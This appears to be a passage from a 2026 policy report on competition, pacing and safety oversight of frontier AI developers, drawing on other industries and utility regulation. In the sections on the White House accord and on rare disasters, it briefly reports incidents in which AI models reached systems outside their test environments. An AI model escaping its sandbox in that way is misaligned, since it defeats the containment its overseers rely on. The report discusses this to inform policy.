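- Democratic governments would seek similar agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei did not offer to slow down alone, and he thinks stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable. He wants an extra year or two to study current models before much more dangerous ones arrive. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks well enough to be worth studying for this purpose.

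Leaders of rival companies backed him within days (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Fudenberg and Koh name Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the supporters. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need.

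This support fits the idea of a race in which every developer would prefer a slower pace but none will slow down first. However, stating support requires little of a company. At the end of September, OpenAI launched a range of products that make AI more independent, and it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors. A company might do this because of competitive pressure or because it never meant to slow down.

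In November, METR estimated that the pace of improvement at Anthropic had doubled, which supports Amodei's claim that AI has begun to speed up its own development. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could accelerate other developers. That may well be responsible, but it also means competition limits what the public can learn about a dangerous trend.

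In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Even an honest company can misjudge its own progress when conditions change this fast, so the finding strengthens the case for outside evaluators. METR's work does not show that competition caused the acceleration. A developer with no rivals would also gain from using AI to improve its models, although it could do so more slowly.

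### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September: the chip designer Nvidia and the developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies training and deploying the most capable models should have:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, both in training and in use
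- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and to prevent their models from hacking systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed incidents in which models reached systems outside their test environments.

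The accord creates no new legal requirements and sets no limit on the pace of development. Gan points out that it also sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Sacks treated it as proof that they were accepting responsibility, but Amodei called it only "a start". The signatories left open the possibility that government might later turn the measures into law.

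Even so, the accord could help when two developers each cut testing for fear of the other. If all six companies pay for audits, none falls behind by doing so, and the auditors make it harder for a company to hide a broken promise. But the audit reports go to the company's own board, so a rival may never learn of the breach. Gallagher had warned months earlier that audits achieve little if companies write the standards themselves. In accounting, by comparison, an independent body writes the rules under the supervision of a federal regulator.

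In November Amodei proposed legislation that would go further than the accord. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators at every leading developer. It would also set a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, along with broader rules on pace. Anthropic says it has voluntarily started to follow parts of this plan and to work with embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that OpenAI also wants to pace development. Neither company has shown that it will slow down if the other does not.

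### The missing comparison

It is hard to prove that competition caused any of this, because there is no similar AI industry without competition for comparison. Competition also grew while models became more capable, investors put in more money, and safety promises became more expensive to keep. Any of these changes could have made companies less careful.

Comparing releases within one company would help show whether competition shortens testing. Suppose a developer plans 30 days of testing for each major model and completes them unless a rival announces a competing model during that time, in which case it cuts testing to 12 days on average. That would be good evidence that competition shortens testing, especially if the updates were of similar size. Knowing whether the shorter tests missed more problems would be even more useful.

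Researchers would need the planned and actual dates of each test, the staff and computing power involved, and any warnings still unresolved at launch. The plans would have to date from before a rival's announcement, or a company could later claim it had always meant to test for 12 days. Developers are unlikely to publish such records, and sharing launch plans with one another could break antitrust law. An embedded evaluator working at several companies could collect the records in confidence and publish only the averages.

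## Competition, safety and quality in other industries

In some older industries, unlike in AI, competition grew in some places or for some firms but not others, so researchers could check whether safety or quality changed with it. Competition made vehicle inspectors dishonest and may have made credit ratings less accurate, but it seems to have saved lives in English hospitals.

### Vehicle emissions tests

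New York State licenses private garages to test car emissions. Most of these garages also repair cars, so they have a reason to keep the owner happy. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests from 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010 and found that owners whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Losing a customer was expensive. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost over $2,200 a year, and garages typically kept about half of that as gross margin.

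The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages couldn't offer discounts, but they could attract customers by passing their cars. Each extra rival within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points, and slightly more after the researchers allowed for differences between cars. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so each extra rival turned about one in a hundred failures into a pass. The effect of the first rival was about three times as large.

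Bennett and colleagues checked whether cars near clusters of garages were just cleaner. They looked at 442 garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and had no customers to lose. Pass rates at these garages did not rise with the number of garages nearby. Extra rivals also made no difference to pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners seldom shop around.

The best evidence of cheating is that competition raised pass rates for cars from 2000 or earlier but had almost no effect on newer cars, where cheating was harder. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before the test, but this also resets several indicators that show whether the car has checked its own systems. The test allowed two unset indicators in the older cars and only one in the newer ones. So a fairly small change to the test removed most of the problem, whereas ordinary enforcement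 had not, even though in 2010 the state audited every garage at least once, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

New garages responded to nearby rivals more strongly than established ones did, probably because they had few customers and the fixed price ruled out introductory offers. The evidence of cheating is statistical, and garages don't choose their locations at random, but the fleet garages and the indicator rule make an innocent explanation implausible.

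Competition can also encourage manufacturers to cheat. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that found more cheating among carmakers that faced fiercer competition, as measured by their market share and the number of similar models on sale. Volkswagen cheated by installing devices that detected when a car was in a laboratory and changed how it ran.

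Bennett and colleagues also mention an earlier study, which found that American liver transplant centres with competitors put patients in intensive care unnecessarily, because sicker patients moved up the queue for a liver. Their rivals did the same, so the livers went to much the same patients as they would have if every centre had been honest. This resembles the earlier example of two AI developers who both cut testing and gain no lead.

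### Credit ratings

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay. The borrower usually pays for the rating, and investors use it for free. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), dominated the business until a third, Fitch, expanded. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, relied on the fact that Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others.

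Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings where Fitch gained more market share. The increase was modest, with a typical rise in competition moving about one bond in 17 up by one step. The loss of accuracy looks more serious. In industries where Fitch had a small share, companies S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated as sound, compared with only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch had a large share. Ratings also became a poorer guide to the interest investors demanded.

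Becker and Milbourn think competition made a good reputation less valuable to credit rating agencies. Suppose a generous rating earns an agency an extra $1 million now but carries a 10 per cent chance of exposure, which would destroy future profits worth $15 million. The expected loss is $1.5 million, so the agency does better by rating honestly. If a new rival halves those future profits, the expected loss falls to $750,000 and the generous rating becomes more profitable. The argument is strongest when mistakes take years to come out, as they do with a twenty-year bond.

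Later studies disagree. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) used the same measure of competition but allowed for unrecorded differences between industries, and found no link between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall* (Flynn and Ghent, 2018) looked at more complicated securities and found that new agencies gave higher ratings than established ones. It also found some evidence that the established agencies became more generous as the newcomers gained market share. *Intensified competition and the impact on credit ratings in the RMBS market* (van Breemen, Fabozzi and Vink, 2022) studied mortgage securities sold between 2017 and 2020. It found that agencies changed their standards when a rival's market share changed, but some became stricter and others more lenient. Competition therefore probably affects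 ratings, but it is much less certain that it always inflates them.

The kind of competitor may also matter. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality...*, found that S&P's ratings improved after Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, began to cover the same companies. Investors lose money when a rating is wrong, so an agency they pay has more reason to be accurate. But Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate.

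### English hospitals

Competition between hospitals in England seems to have worked better only after the rules changed, even though patients suffer directly from bad treatment. During the 1990s, local health authorities bought treatment from hospitals and bargained over the price. Carol Propper and colleagues found that heart attack patients were more likely to die where hospitals faced more competition, although waiting times fell. Health authorities could easily compare prices and waiting times but not death rates, which weren't published, so hospitals probably cut back on the quality that buyers couldn't see.

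In 2006 the government gave NHS patients in England a choice of four or five hospitals. Hospitals now received a fixed price for each treatment, so they could no longer compete on price (NBER, *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes*). Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013) compared hospitals that had many potential rivals with hospitals that had few, before and after the change. Death rates fell more where competition was stronger, and costs did not rise. Cooper and colleagues (2011) also found that deaths from heart attacks fell more where competition was stronger.

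Ambulance crews take most heart attack patients to a nearby hospital, so these patients did not choose where they were treated. If competition caused the fall in deaths, competition for other patients must have improved the hospital as a whole. Bloom, Propper and colleagues provide some support for this. They found that an extra rival raised a hospital's management quality score by 0.4 standard deviations and survival after emergency heart attacks by 9.7 per cent, according to their abstract, quoted in Pack's *How increased 'competition' can improve hospitals*. Still, Mordoh (2011) noted in a review that most studies treat the hospital as a "black box" and don't investigate how it responds to competition.

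The improvement did not extend to every treatment. Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2021), in *Hospital competition and quality for non‐emergency patients in the English NHS*, found that public hospitals with more rivals provided worse hip and knee replacements after the reform, and made patients wait longer for them. The likely reason is that the fixed price was too low. If the government pays £5,000 for an operation that costs £5,500, a hospital loses £500 on every extra patient, so attracting patients with better surgery increases its losses.

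### Nuclear power and airlines

From the late 1990s, electricity companies sold about half of America's nuclear reactors to independent producers, which had to sell their power at market prices. The other half stayed with utilities whose prices were set by regulators according to costs. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the two groups before and after the sales. The sold reactors had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer unplanned power changes of the kind that indicate a malfunction. Their workers also received less radiation. These reactors generated more electricity than before, so they had not become safer by running less.

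Hausman suggests that the new owners took more care because a shutdown cost them more. A finished reactor is cheap to run, so at market prices each day of operation earns a large profit. Under cost-based prices, a utility might pass part of a shutdown's cost on to its customers. She stresses that this incentive depends on a strict safety regulator that can close a dangerous plant. An owner about to retire a plant would also have less reason to repair it.

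In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) repeated the analysis for unplanned shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in its methods and data. They found a much smaller improvement, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman has published a reply. The sales also brought more reactors under the same owners, so experienced management could explain some of any improvement. There is decent evidence that market prices did not make everyday safety worse, but it is doubtful that they made it better.

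Regulatory scrutiny may have helped more. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors with longer licensing reviews later reported fewer safety events, even after many statistical controls. This is a correlation, however, and the longer reviews may not have been more careful.

Airlines are a similar case with weaker evidence. Congress gave up control of American fares and routes after 1978 but left the Federal Aviation Administration in charge of safety, and accident rates kept falling. However, every airline was deregulated at about the same time, so there is no comparison group, and aircraft were improving anyway. The economist Nancy Rose found in 1990 that lower profits went with more accidents, especially at smaller airlines. This suggests that financial pressure can reduce safety even while an industry's overall record improves.

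### Four conditions

Four conditions help explain why competition had such different effects: whether customers can see the quality in question, whether they bear the harm when it is poor, whether the price is fixed, and whether a separate regulator enforces a minimum safety standard.

| Industry | Can customers see it? | Do they bear the harm? | Fixed price? | Safety regulator? | Result of competition |
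|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | They see a pass or a fail | Mostly others do | Yes | Yes, but garages evaded it | More false passes |
| Credit ratings | Borrowers see the grade, but errors take years to emerge | Investors do | No | Weak | Probably less accurate, but disputed |
| English hospitals, 1990s | Waiting times, but not death rates | Yes | No | Weak | More heart attack deaths |
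| English hospitals after 2006 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fewer deaths, but worse hip and knee surgery |
| Nuclear reactors | No | Mostly others do | Not after the sale | Strong | No clear harm |
| Airlines | Rarely | Yes | No | Strong | No clear harm |

A fixed price stops companies from competing on price, so they offer more of whatever else their customers want. The garages and the reformed hospitals both had fixed prices, but their outcomes differed because drivers want their cars to pass inspection, while patients want to recover.

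The nuclear case is the most encouraging for anyone worried about harm to people who aren't customers. Customers did nothing to keep reactors safe, because a household can't tell which reactor produced its electricity and the people near a reactor would suffer most from an accident. But a regulator could close a carelessly run plant, which would cost the owner money, and competition then gave owners a stronger reason to avoid that loss.

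Six cases can't show how much each condition matters, particularly since several conditions changed together in England. But they suggest that competition should improve the kinds of quality that paying customers can see and care about, while other kinds depend on a minimum standard that companies can't easily evade.

### Where AI stands

AI largely meets the first two conditions for product quality but not for safety. Programmers notice a coding tool's errors and suffer from them. But they can't see how carefully its developer tested whether it could help someone make biological weapons, and they are unlikely to be the victims if the testing was poor.

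AI most resembles emissions testing when a model refuses a request. The customer notices the refusal, just as a driver notices a failed test, and can take the request to a rival. A developer might therefore make its model more permissive to keep customers. The pressure is probably weaker than it was on the garages, because every driver wants a pass and very few customers want help with a crime. Most of the business developers lose through refusals comes from people with harmless requests. A developer that gets better at distinguishing harmless requests from criminal ones can please those customers without helping criminals.

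Prices for AI are not fixed, so a new developer can attract customers with a discount instead of laxer safeguards. However, when buyers can compare prices but not safety, a company can fund its discount by spending less on safety, as the hospitals of the 1990s illustrate.

AI is weakest on the fourth condition. No US regulator has a power over AI as clear as the nuclear regulator's power to shut down an unsafe plant. In June 2026 the government had to use export controls to restrict Anthropic's newest models. Developers can't be sure that such improvised action will follow every serious lapse, so they have less reason to prevent one.

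The studies of garages and rating agencies also apply to AI auditors, perhaps better than they apply to developers. Garages and rating agencies are paid to judge someone else's product, and the White House accord gives outside auditors a similar job. If each developer chooses and pays its own auditor, auditors could win business by being lenient, and more auditors might then mean worse audits. The emissions rule suggests making the tests harder to manipulate. Pressure from a regulator may also help. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016 and found that such pressure weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings for market share. The paper also found that Moody's and S&P became more generous after Fitch gained share but stricter after a smaller agency did, so the number of auditors alone would be a poor guide to their honesty.

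### Rare disasters

All of these studies measure harms that happen often enough to count, so they cannot measure how competition affects the risk of rare catastrophes. If 50 reactors each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a meltdown every year, the chance of fifteen years without one would be 93 per cent. If competition doubled the risk, that chance would still be 86 per cent, so fifteen years without a meltdown would provide almost no evidence about whether the risk had doubled.

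Hausman acknowledges this problem. She uses fires and malfunctions because they probably become more common when a disaster becomes more likely. That is reasonable for a reactor, where engineers know many of the ways a small fault can grow into a large one. But an owner may have good reason to prevent small faults and still have too little reason to prevent a disaster.

Suppose a reactor earns $1 million a day. A $2 million repair that lowers the chance of a 60-day shutdown by 5 percentage points saves the owner $3 million on average, so the owner pays for it. Another $2 million precaution lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 1 in 10,000, which is worth $10 million to society. But if the owner can lose at most $5 billion, the precaution is worth only $500,000 to the owner, who will skip it unless a regulator requires it. Real limits on liability have been even lower. *Preparing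 for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) put the liability coverage that American law then required of nuclear plants at about $660 million.

AI differs from nuclear power in two ways that weaken the comparison. The new owners bought existing reactors and sold the same electricity as everyone else, so they had nothing to gain from being first with a more powerful design. In the formal models, that gain drives the race. A reactor also changes little from year to year, so its past faults help predict future ones. AI developers replace their models every few months, and a new model may be dangerous in ways that its predecessor was not.

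Researchers could still count smaller AI failures, such as models that reach systems outside their test environments. Nuclear plants must report comparable events to their regulator under standard definitions, which allowed Hausman, and later Lei and Tsai, to compare the plants. Without similar rules for AI, a developer that looked harder for failures would appear more dangerous than one that didn't.

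## What utility regulation did to earlier markets and does to data centres

Supporters of utility rules for AI hope to open up markets that a few suppliers already dominate. American history shows how most of their tools have worked, since governments have required equal treatment, capped prices, licensed entry and broken up a company. Some of these rules let new companies in, while others kept them out for forty years.

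### Railways and trucks

The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required railways to charge "reasonable and just" rates, publish them and stop giving favoured customers secret discounts. It created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to enforce these duties. Congress reused much of the act's wording in the Communications Act of 1934, and Ramzanali and Rajan took the main sentence of their draft neutrality law from the 1934 act.

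The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 came too late to protect Standard Oil's competitors. By the early 1880s Standard Oil already refined about nine-tenths of American oil, partly because of railway rebates, and it took an antitrust suit to break the company up in 1911. The Interstate Commerce Commission was also weak at first. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that the commission could reject an unreasonable rate but could not set a new one, and Congress did not give it that power until 1906. This history supports writing equal-treatment rules for AI early, because a ban on favours does not undo the advantages that past favours produced.

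In the 1930s trucks were taking freight from the railways, and the railways asked Congress to regulate them. Under the Motor Carrier Act of 1935, existing trucking companies could keep their routes, but a newcomer had to persuade the Interstate Commerce Commission that the public needed another carrier. Railways and established truckers could object. Some permits covered only certain goods in one direction, so trucks drove home empty.

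The trade in these permits is good evidence that the system raised prices. Companies paid large sums for permits that came with no trucks or depots, presumably because a permit let them charge more than they could have in an open market. After Congress relaxed the rules in 1980, permits lost almost all their value, and the number of licensed carriers more than doubled within ten years.

Congress also let railways set most of their own rates from 1980. Average inflation-adjusted rates fell by more than a third over the next two decades, even though mergers left only a handful of large railways. Railways' costs fell because they could now abandon unprofitable lines and sign private contracts with customers.

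### Telephones

For most of the twentieth century, regulators controlled telephone prices and largely protected AT&T's Bell System from competition. Before its break-up, AT&T had more than 85 per cent of local service, 85 per cent of long-distance service and 82 per cent of the equipment market, according to Lawrence. A rival would have struggled to duplicate the local wires. Other companies could easily have made telephones, but AT&T used its control of the wires to keep them out.

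The first big change was an interoperability rule, the *Carterfone* decision of 1968. The Carterfone connected two-way radios to telephone lines, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that customers could attach it and any other outside equipment that did not harm the network. AT&T then insisted that customers rent a protective device from it. This obstacle lasted until the FCC replaced the device with technical standards in the 1970s. New equipment makers still entered the market, but the local Bell companies kept buying mainly from their parent company.

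Structural separation changed that at the start of 1984, when AT&T gave up its local telephone companies to settle a government antitrust suit but kept its long-distance and manufacturing businesses. Lawrence reports that the local companies bought 92 per cent of their equipment from Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, in 1982 and 58 per cent in 1986. The buyers were the same and their needs had changed little, so the change of owner probably explains a good part of the drop, though many of them also wanted the new digital switches that Canada's Northern Telecom was selling.

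AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 per cent in 1984 to a little over half ten years later. Separation contributed to this, but so did the settlement's requirement that local companies give every long-distance carrier an equally good connection. Customers of MCI, AT&T's main rival, then no longer had to dial extra digits. The effect on prices is harder to isolate. Long-distance calls became much cheaper, but the FCC was also cutting the fees that carriers paid local companies, from about 17 cents a minute in 1984 to about 7 cents by the early 1990s. Households made up part of the difference through a new monthly charge.

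Opponents of AT&T's break-up feared it would harm Bell Laboratories, the company's research centre. Lawrence cites an analysis of patents which found that innovation in telecommunications became faster and more varied after the break-up, and that Bell Laboratories produced no fewer high-quality patents. The break-up can't explain all of this, because electronics was advancing quickly anyway.

The separation did not last. In 2005 one of the former local companies bought AT&T and took its name. By then, mobile networks and cable companies had given most customers other ways to make a call.

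### Airlines

From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly each interstate route and what they could charge. The sixteen airlines that already flew the main national routes, known as trunk carriers, kept those routes. Between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to become trunk carriers and approved none. Mergers meanwhile reduced the original sixteen to about ten.

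The board had no authority over flights within a single state, so fares on those flights can be compared with the fares it regulated. In 1965 the legal scholar Michael Levine pointed out that Pacific Southwest Airlines charged less than half as much to fly between Los Angeles and San Francisco as the regulated airlines charged between Boston and Washington, a somewhat longer trip. Defenders of the board attributed the difference to California's good weather and heavy traffic, but Southwest Airlines later offered similarly low fares within Texas.

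Regulated airlines could not win passengers with lower fares, so they competed by offering more frequent flights and better meals, much as New York's garages competed by offering lenient tests. Their planes often flew about half full. This benefited passengers who valued the extra space and service, but people who would have preferred a cheap ticket stayed at home or drove.

Congress began to remove its controls on airlines in 1978. Dozens of new airlines entered the market, and fares fell. Fares had already been falling for decades as aircraft improved, so comparing fares before and after 1978 exaggerates the effect of deregulation. The economists Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston estimated that by the 1990s fares were roughly a fifth lower than they would have been under continued regulation. But most of the new airlines failed, and four companies now carry most domestic passengers.

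### Electricity prices

Wisconsin and New York set up powerful state commissions in 1907, according to a history of electricity regulation from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Wisconsin's law, which other states copied, let its commission set rates and decide whether new companies could enter the market. Economists assumed for decades, though nobody had checked, that such commissions kept electricity prices well below what a monopolist would charge.

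In *What Can Regulators Regulate?* (1962), Stigler and Friedland compared electricity prices across states in the early 1920s, when about a third of states did not yet regulate them. After allowing for differences in income, urban population, fuel prices and cheap hydroelectric power, they found that prices in regulated states were less than 5 per cent lower, a gap that could have been due to chance. They suggested that power companies had little room to overcharge because customers and capital could move elsewhere.

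The 5 per cent figure was a mistake. The economist Sam Peltzman explained in Chicago Booth Review (1993) that the original data marked each regulated state with a 10 instead of a 1, which made the estimated effect ten times too small. Stigler and Friedland also used base-10 instead of natural logarithms, which shrank it by a further factor of 2.3. With both errors corrected, the same data imply that regulation lowered prices by about a quarter and raised output by more than half. The corrected estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance, so the study that led many economists to doubt price regulation contained weak evidence for it.

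Peltzman says that later research superseded these figures. He also describes a 1972 survey of the studies that followed, in which William Jordan found that regulation typically raised prices and reduced output in industries that could have been competitive, mainly in transport, and did little to lower prices where there was a monopoly. The record of trucks and airlines fits his finding about potentially competitive industries well, but the corrected electricity figures make his finding about monopolies less certain.

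### Why an allowed return rewards overbuilding

Even a commission that holds prices down may cause a company to waste money. Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, worked out why. Suppose that investors require a return *r* on their money and the regulator allows a return *s*. Nobody knows *r* exactly, and a company that earns less than *r* cannot raise money for new projects, so regulators tend to set *s* a little higher. If the company has capital *K*, its profit beyond what investors require is:

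**extra profit = (s − r) × K**

A company that already charges the most its regulator allows can increase this profit only by increasing its capital.

Suppose that investors require a 7 per cent return and the regulator allows 9 per cent. An electricity company that needs more capacity for the hottest afternoons of the year can build a power plant for $1 billion, or pay factories $40 million a year to shut down their machines on those afternoons. Excluding fuel, the plant would cost customers $115 million a year, with $90 million for the return and $25 million for annual depreciation over forty years. But the plant would earn the company's owners $20 million a year more than the return they require. The payments to factories would earn them nothing, because the regulator lets the company recover only what it spends on them. The company therefore has a reason to propose the plant, even though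 it would cost customers $75 million a year more.

A regulator could not solve this by setting the allowed return closer to 7 per cent, according to the lecture notes *The Averch-Johnson Effect*. At 8 per cent the company still gains from every extra dollar of capital, and it now needs $2 billion of plant to earn the same $20 million. At exactly 7 per cent it gains nothing from building too much, but also nothing from saving money.

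Regulators have better remedies for overbuilding. They can audit large projects before approving them. They also usually leave prices unchanged for a year or more between reviews, so a company that cuts its costs in the meantime keeps the savings. Studies broadly suggest that regulated companies built too much, though power plants of different types and ages are difficult to compare.

Averch and Johnson also found that a regulated company has an incentive to expand into other regulated markets, even at a loss, because the extra capital raises the total profit regulators allow it to earn. This expansion could drive out companies with lower costs. Averch and Johnson applied the model to the telephone and telegraph industry, where AT&T was active in several markets.

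### Internet access

Net neutrality rules stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful websites, or charging them for priority. They are the closest recent precedent for a neutrality law covering AI models. Their legal basis was always uncertain because it depended on whether internet access counts as a telecommunications service under the Communications Act. The FCC decided in 2015 that it does, in 2017 that it doesn't, and in 2024 that it does. On 2 January 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that it is an information service, which ended the national rules. Six months earlier, the Supreme Court had decided that judges should no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of such laws.

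The national rules were in force only from 2015 to 2018, too briefly to show much about entry or prices. Supporters had warned that providers would charge websites for fast delivery once the rules ended, while opponents had predicted a surge of investment. Neither change was large enough to stand out. California passed its own neutrality law in 2018, and providers knew that a future FCC might restore the national rules, so they never operated in a market clearly free of neutrality rules.

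The history is more informative about how to write such a rule. It supports Ramzanali and Rajan's preference for a new statute over an FTC rule, because a statute that clearly covered internet access would have survived the changes of president and the court's decision.

### Leaving a cloud provider

Europe is trying out portability rules for the cloud layer. From 12 January 2027, cloud providers covered by the European Union's Data Act may not charge customers for switching (Nordqvist 2026, *EU cloud switching fees end in January*). The ban covers the fee for taking data out, whether the customer is moving to another provider or to its own computers. Before that date, providers may recover costs directly linked to the switch.

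The EU's Data Act seems to have had some effect before its ban on switching fees began. In early 2024, within weeks of the Act entering into force, Google, Amazon and Microsoft all said they would stop charging customers for moving their data out if they were leaving altogether. British regulators were examining the same fees at the time, so the Act may not be the only reason.

Nobody can yet measure whether more customers switch, and the detailed rules are unfinished. The Dutch regulator's 52-page guidance, which includes a checklist of 28 questions for contracts, was still a draft in October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Cloud providers lose switching fees in January 2027, ACM guidance says*). The European Commission's *Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms on data access and use* includes standard clauses for cloud contracts, but companies do not have to use them.

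The effect may also be modest. Nordqvist notes that customers will still pay for their own migration work and can still face charges for moving data between two clouds used in parallel. The exit fee was often the smaller part of the cost of leaving, so many customers could still be unable to afford to leave without it.

### Entry, prices and innovation

Each of these cases gives better evidence on some outcomes than on others.

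| Case | Main tool | Entry | Prices | Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks, 1935–1980 | Entry licensing | Few newcomers | Higher | Little evidence |
| Airlines, 1938–1978 | Entry licensing and fare control | No new trunk carriers | Higher | Better service, few cheap fares |
| Telephone equipment, from 1968 | Interoperability | Nearly twice as many makers | Little evidence | Many new devices |
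| AT&T, from 1984 | Separation and equal treatment | AT&T lost much of its market | Lower, partly for other reasons | More patents |
| Electricity, early 1920s | Rate regulation | Commissions could refuse newcomers | Perhaps a quarter lower | Little evidence |
| European cloud, from 2024 | Portability | Too early to tell | Lower exit fees | Too early to tell |

Telephone service is the only one of these industries in which utility-style rules clearly displaced a dominant company. Regulators concentrated on one bottleneck, the local wires, and opened the businesses on either side of it to competition. The cloud and model layers have similar bottlenecks wherever an application can't easily change supplier. AT&T's reluctance over the Carterfone also suggests that a general duty of openness needs technical standards, since a company can technically comply with the duty and still make connection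 expensive.

Entry licensing in both transport industries protected the companies that already had permits. Jayapal's federal charters for AI companies risk doing the same, although she would use them to impose safety tests, while the transport regulators mostly used licences to limit competition.

### Special terms for data centres

Electricity is the one part of AI's infrastructure that American utility regulators already control. State public utility commissions set the prices that local monopolies charge and decide which new plants and power lines customers should pay for. They oversee about $200 billion of utility spending a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Affordability and Climate Agendas Run Through State Regulators*. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale power markets and transmission between states.

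Commissions traditionally spread the cost of new equipment across all customers, because demand grew slowly among many of them. That method works badly when a single data centre uses as much power as a city. Suppose a utility has costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so the average price is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then asks for another 5 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If serving it adds $300 million to annual costs, the average price falls to 8.7 cents and everybody gains. If serving it adds $800 million, the average price rises to 12 cents. If the utility builds plants that add $800 million to annual costs and the data centre never opens, the remaining customers pay 18 cents.

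Many commissions have responded with a large-load tariff, a standard set of terms for customers above a certain size. Utility Dive reported in March 2026 that 36 states had 77 such tariffs in place or under consideration. Regulators approved 29 of them in 2025, compared with 14 in the previous seven years. Newer tariffs usually apply to customers that need at least 50 megawatts. They typically require a long contract, a minimum payment, an exit fee and financial security in case the project fails.

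Idaho law requires any new customer above 50 megawatts to have a contract approved by the state utility commission. The contract must show that the customer will pay its share of new plants and lines and leave other customers no worse off (Competition Policy International, *State Utility Regulators Emerge as Key Gatekeepers for AI Data Center Expansion*, 2026).

### Ohio's experiment

AEP Ohio, the largest utility in Ohio, had requests from 50 data centre customers for 30 gigawatts, roughly three times New York City's peak demand, according to E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*. It stopped connecting new data centres and asked the state commission for special terms. The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio's *PUCO orders AEP Ohio to create data center specific tariff* (2025) lists the two coalitions that then proposed rival settlements. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and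 a manufacturers' group backed one. AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and Walmart backed the other, which the commission adopted in July 2025.

Large new data centres in AEP Ohio's area must now pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less (Power Magazine's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio's Landmark Data Center Tariff*). A company that reserved 500 megawatts and used only 200 would pay for 425.

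The requests shrank quickly. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks further* reports that by February 2026 data centre companies had signed agreements under the new terms for 5.6 gigawatts. AEP Ohio says the terms got rid of speculators, which is plausible because asking for power used to cost little and a developer could ask several utilities to supply the same project. But the figures don't show how many serious projects moved to states with easier terms.

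Ohio's terms are also one way to handle the rationing problem that comes with a duty to serve, because they favour customers willing to commit money for a long time. This is less arbitrary than a queue, but it suits large companies such as Amazon better than start-ups.

Manufacturers have challenged the tariff in the Ohio Supreme Court. According to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026), they argue that a utility should not be able to single out one industry, and that AEP Ohio never proved the demand was real. The first argument, like any nondiscrimination rule, raises the question of which customers are similarly placed. In its survey *State Regulation Of Data Centers* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects courts to accept separate rates for data centres where these reflect the cost of serving them, as courts already do for households and factories.

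### Who pays

It is too early to know whether large-load tariffs protect other customers. Louisa Eberle of the Regulatory Assistance Project, a non-profit, says in Utility Dive that many states have yet to decide how to divide the cost of new plants and lines among their customers. A tariff can set what a data centre pays for its own connection and still leave households paying for a power plant that the data centre made necessary.

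The evidence so far is mixed on whether data centres raise or lower electricity rates. In *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), the consultancy E3 found that states with growing demand had the smallest rate increases, while California and New York had falling demand and the largest increases. This fits the idea that a big new customer can help cover fixed costs, but states differ in many other ways. E3 also says data centres are one of several causes of higher prices in the Mid-Atlantic power market.

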